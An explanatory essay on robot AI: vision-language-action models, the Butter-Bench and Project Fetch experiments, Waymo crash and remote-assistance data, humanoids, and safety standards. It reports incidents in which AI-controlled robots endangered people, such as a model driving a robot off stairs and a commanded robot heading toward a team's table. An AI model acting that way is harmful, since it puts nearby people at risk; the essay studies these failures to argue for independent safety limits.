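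### From RT-2 to the systems of 2026

Google DeepMind introduced the term "vision-language-action model" with *RT-2* (2023). Its researchers took models already trained on images and text from the web and trained them further on recordings of robots. They wrote each movement as text tokens, so the model could produce a movement the same way it produced a sentence. For instance, if a robot's hand can move up to five centimetres either way in one command, dividing that range into 256 numbered positions would give steps of about 0.4 millimetres.

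*RT-2* reports that training on web data helped its robots cope with situations missing from the robot recordings. This benefit is the main reason to build a robot on a language model. A robot that has never handled a kettle can still use what the model learned from pictures and descriptions of kettles.

OpenVLA, which researchers released freely in June 2024, made this approach available to other laboratories. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 970,000 robot demonstrations. That October the start-up Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which doesn't write its movements as tokens. It uses flow matching, which starts with a chunk of random numbers and improves all of them together over n small steps:

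new chunk = old chunk + (1/n) × direction computed by the model

With n = 10, the model produces a whole chunk in ten rounds. If each of 50 commands contained seven numbers, a model that wrote one number at a time would need 350 rounds.

Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0, a general model, could control a robot without any training on robot movements, either by writing code or by following a few examples in its instructions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) paired a planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with a separate movement model. In the warehouse, the planner might divide "process this return" into opening the parcel, looking for cracks and putting the kettle in the right bin, and pass each step to the movement model. Google reports that the planner does better with more computing time, and it can take that time because the other model handles the movements.

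The robot company Figure also divides the work this way. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Butter-Bench* that such companies use planners much smaller than the best language models, partly for speed. In their view, the movement model is still what limits robots at chores like unloading a dishwasher. The 2026 methods for reducing delay are meant to improve that model. *πR²* based its realistic delays on how much computation GR00T-N1.7, a recent robot model from Nvidia, needs.

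### What carries over from software agents

A robot's planner works much like a software agent. It divides a goal into parts, calls tools (including the movement model) and takes instructions in plain English. Better language models can therefore improve the planning with little extra work.

Movement data are harder to obtain than text. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded the joint angles involved in packing kettles. Developers have to collect many of the examples they need, often by having a person guide a robot through the task.

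Robots also take longer to practise than software agents. A developer can run thousands of copies of an imitation website and restart each one instantly. A single robot needs nearly 17 hours for a thousand one-minute attempts, and someone has to put objects such as a kettle back after each one. Simulated robots can practise faster, but Sharrock and colleagues warn that simulations don't reliably predict the messiness of the real world.

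Robots have no undo command, so their failures take more work to fix. A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day and succeeds at 95% of them fails 50 times. If a worker needs three minutes to sort out each failure, that takes two and a half hours a day.

| Success per pick | Failures in 1,000 picks | Worker's time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 2 h 30 min |
| 99% | 10 | 30 min |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3 min |

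If the robot could detect every failure and try again with the same chance of success, only 2.5 items a day would need a worker. But a kettle that is too slippery to grip the first time will probably still be too slippery on the second try. And if one failure in ten breaks the item, the shop still loses five items a day.

### Language models as robot planners

Butter-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, tests the planner alone. Sharrock and colleagues put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with no arms, so it needed no movement model. At each step the language model reasoned and chose an action, such as driving a set distance, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or sending a message. The robot's ordinary navigation software handled the rest.

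Six models each attempted every task five times. Three people did the same tasks by controlling the robot through a web page, without knowing the building's layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
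| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to four metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 27% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models is much less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 12 of its 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 11. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% score on route planning to luck, because repeated failed attempts made the robot drift around a corner until it was close enough to its destination.

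Many failures involved people. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery, before anyone could have taken the butter. A model also drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving it closer to photograph them and warn its users.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the model Google had trained for planning in robots, averaged only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the extra training didn't help, but this is too strong, because they didn't know which version of Gemini the model was built on. The robotics model was about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the general model may have scored higher just because it was larger. All six models date from 2025, and later ones may do much better.

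A language model can also write the program that controls a robot. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't robotics experts had a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Four worked with Claude and four without. The Claude team finished seven of eight tasks and the other team six, and on the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 beforehand and found that it couldn't do the job alone, since it had trouble even connecting to the robot.

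*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher connected the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands.

| | Time for the four tasks both teams completed | Lines of code written |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) | 9 min 35 s | 1,045 |

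In less than a year, Claude went from failing to connect to finishing these tasks about 19 times faster than the better of the two teams, though teams of beginners are a weak baseline. Connecting to an unfamiliar robot and reading its sensors is mostly programming, where software agents have improved quickly.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program positioned the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the pushes precisely. People using a handheld controller had learned to do this by watching where the ball went and adjusting. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the hardware was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues expect that current models could succeed with more time and a better scaffold.

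### Robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxis provide much better field evidence than laboratory robots. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest American service. Its cars are Level 4 on the car industry's scale, meaning they drive without human supervision under certain conditions. A passenger who only enters a destination would be an observer, or L5, on the scale for software agents.

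*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where the crash rate was 4% higher but there were few miles to compare.

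In *Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, researchers had to decide from written descriptions which crashes were serious enough to count, because companies report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. The study calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. It also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis avoid causing crashes by braking so abruptly that others hit them.

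Waymo has published crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which is close to the IIHS result. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or about three where it would have expected 58 with human drivers. With so few cases, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%.

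Waymo chose the method, but it uses public crash reports and lists the incidents so others can check them. Deaths are still too rare to compare. The US has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only three or four over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after Texas officials reported at least 19 cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Its cars illegally passed more buses in January. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still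 running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Waymo's cars have had other problems with unusual situations. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June, after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. These problems don't contradict the lower crash rates, but even if robotaxis reduce injuries overall, they still need to stay out of the way of fire engines.

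### How remote staff help the cars

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant. In January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus's signals were on. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

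The human check made the result worse in this case, because the car had already stopped. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one evidently didn't. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, uses the case to question whether the companies can rely on their cars to do so. It also criticises Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need only a local driving licence. The assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, so this concern may be fair but can't explain that error.

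All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo's letter, one of several that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published, does make it possible to set an upper limit. In February the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars and 400,000 trips a week. Seventy people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or

11,760 × 60 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes per trip.

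That is enough time for several short questions on every trip, but not nearly enough for people to be secretly driving the cars, even if the assistants were always busy. It doesn't settle how much the cars depend on help. Motional, another of the companies, reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to 6%. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show that the total fell.

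Remote assistance also involves a communication delay, which Waymo puts at 150 milliseconds one way for its assistants in America and 250 for those overseas. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Waymo argues that its assistants don't steer and that the car itself has to prevent collisions. In one collision that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. The remote assistant was involved only afterwards, calling the emergency services and directing the car to the kerb.

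Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can't drive it faster than 10 miles an hour.

### Humanoids in factories and homes

The evidence on humanoid robots is thinner and comes mostly from the companies that make them. In November 2025, Figure announced that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. This was real work, but it was one repetitive task in a place arranged for it. A home robot would have to handle different objects and a different layout in every house.

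In October 2025, the start-up 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 home robot. For chores Neo couldn't do, the company offered to have an employee operate it remotely, seeing through its cameras. This gives customers a useful machine sooner, and the employee's movements can help train the model. But it also lets a stranger see inside the home, and unlike Waymo's assistants, the employee controls the machine. Judging such a robot by the chores it completes requires knowing how many a person did.

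### Stopping a robot and limiting its force

One person can advise many robots, but nobody can approve 50 commands a second, and people become less careful at much lower rates. Oversight of a robot's movements therefore depends mostly on limits that ordinary software and hardware enforce.

During Anthropic's first experiment, the Claude team told its robot to move forward at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. A separate program that stopped the robot near obstacles would have prevented this without judging whether the instruction was sensible.

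Industrial robots that work near people commonly use two kinds of limit. The robot can slow down or stop as a person approaches. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so if the robot needs that long to detect her and stop, it has to react while she is at least 0.8 metres away, plus the distance it moves itself. Alternatively, the robot can touch people but has to limit its force and speed. The energy of a moving arm is

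energy = ½ × mass × speed².

A four-kilogram robot arm moving at one metre a second has 2 joules of kinetic energy. At a quarter of that speed it has 0.125 joules, a sixteenth as much. Slowing the arm reduces the harm from a collision whatever the model's objective, but the robot also picks up fewer items in the same time.

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, adding its earlier guidance on robots that share space with workers. The older ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Neither was written mainly for humanoids. An emergency stop normally cuts the power, which is safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but a robot on two legs may fall onto the person who pressed the button. ISO has therefore been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance.

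Stopping can be a problem for cars as well. Robotaxis usually pull over or stop if they lose contact with their assistants, which protects the passengers but may block an ambulance.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety systems that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. If a warehouse robot uses a vision-language-action model to control its movements but has conventional speed limits and a conventional emergency stop, the movement model would probably not need that assessment. Keeping safety functions separate from the model is already good design, and the rule gives manufacturers another reason to do it.

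### Whether robots follow software agents

At the CES trade show in January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented AI as a series of stages, starting with systems that perceive images and speech, then systems that generate text and pictures, then agents, and finally "physical AI" such as robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia sells chips for every stage, so it benefits if customers see robots as the natural next purchase.

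Robots came before today's software agents, the reverse of the order in this section's title. General Motors put an industrial robot to work in 1961, and millions now operate in factories. Most of them resemble fixed workflows more than agents, because they repeat movements that someone programmed. Self-driving cars are more like agents, and they also came earlier. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. *RT-2* also appeared in 2023, before companies began selling many software agents.

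Huang's order works better as a description of how methods spread. Web-trained models made RT-2 possible, and the planners in newer robots use the same loop as software agents. Project Fetch adds some evidence that progress in programming carries over to robots, since Ilie and colleagues say Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills. But that progress helped much more with connecting and programming the robot than with controlling the ball. Waymo took 11 years to get from its first project to a public service, which is a reason not to assume that an impressive demonstration will soon become a dependable product.

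Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, doubts that current training methods will make humanoid robots dexterous. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, while companies train robots mainly on video and on recordings of remotely controlled movements, which contain little or no touch data. Speech and image recognition systems could learn from huge collections of recorded sound and pictures, but nobody has a similar collection for touch. He also warns that a large walking robot carries enough energy to hurt someone if it falls.

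Some results have come faster than this argument implies. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson thought robots would not manage for years. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robot had completed 11, including spreading peanut butter and washing windows. Holson says camera-based systems are doing better than he expected.

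Brooks could reply that completing a chore once is very different from completing it 999 times in 1,000, and that people still do many things with their hands that cameras can't guide, such as finding a key in a pocket. Holson's chores still count against the stronger claim that robots need touch for any delicate work. To test the rest of Brooks's argument, a company would have to publish how often its robots succeed in ordinary homes, with unfamiliar objects and no remote operator. Holson has already set a harder list of chores.
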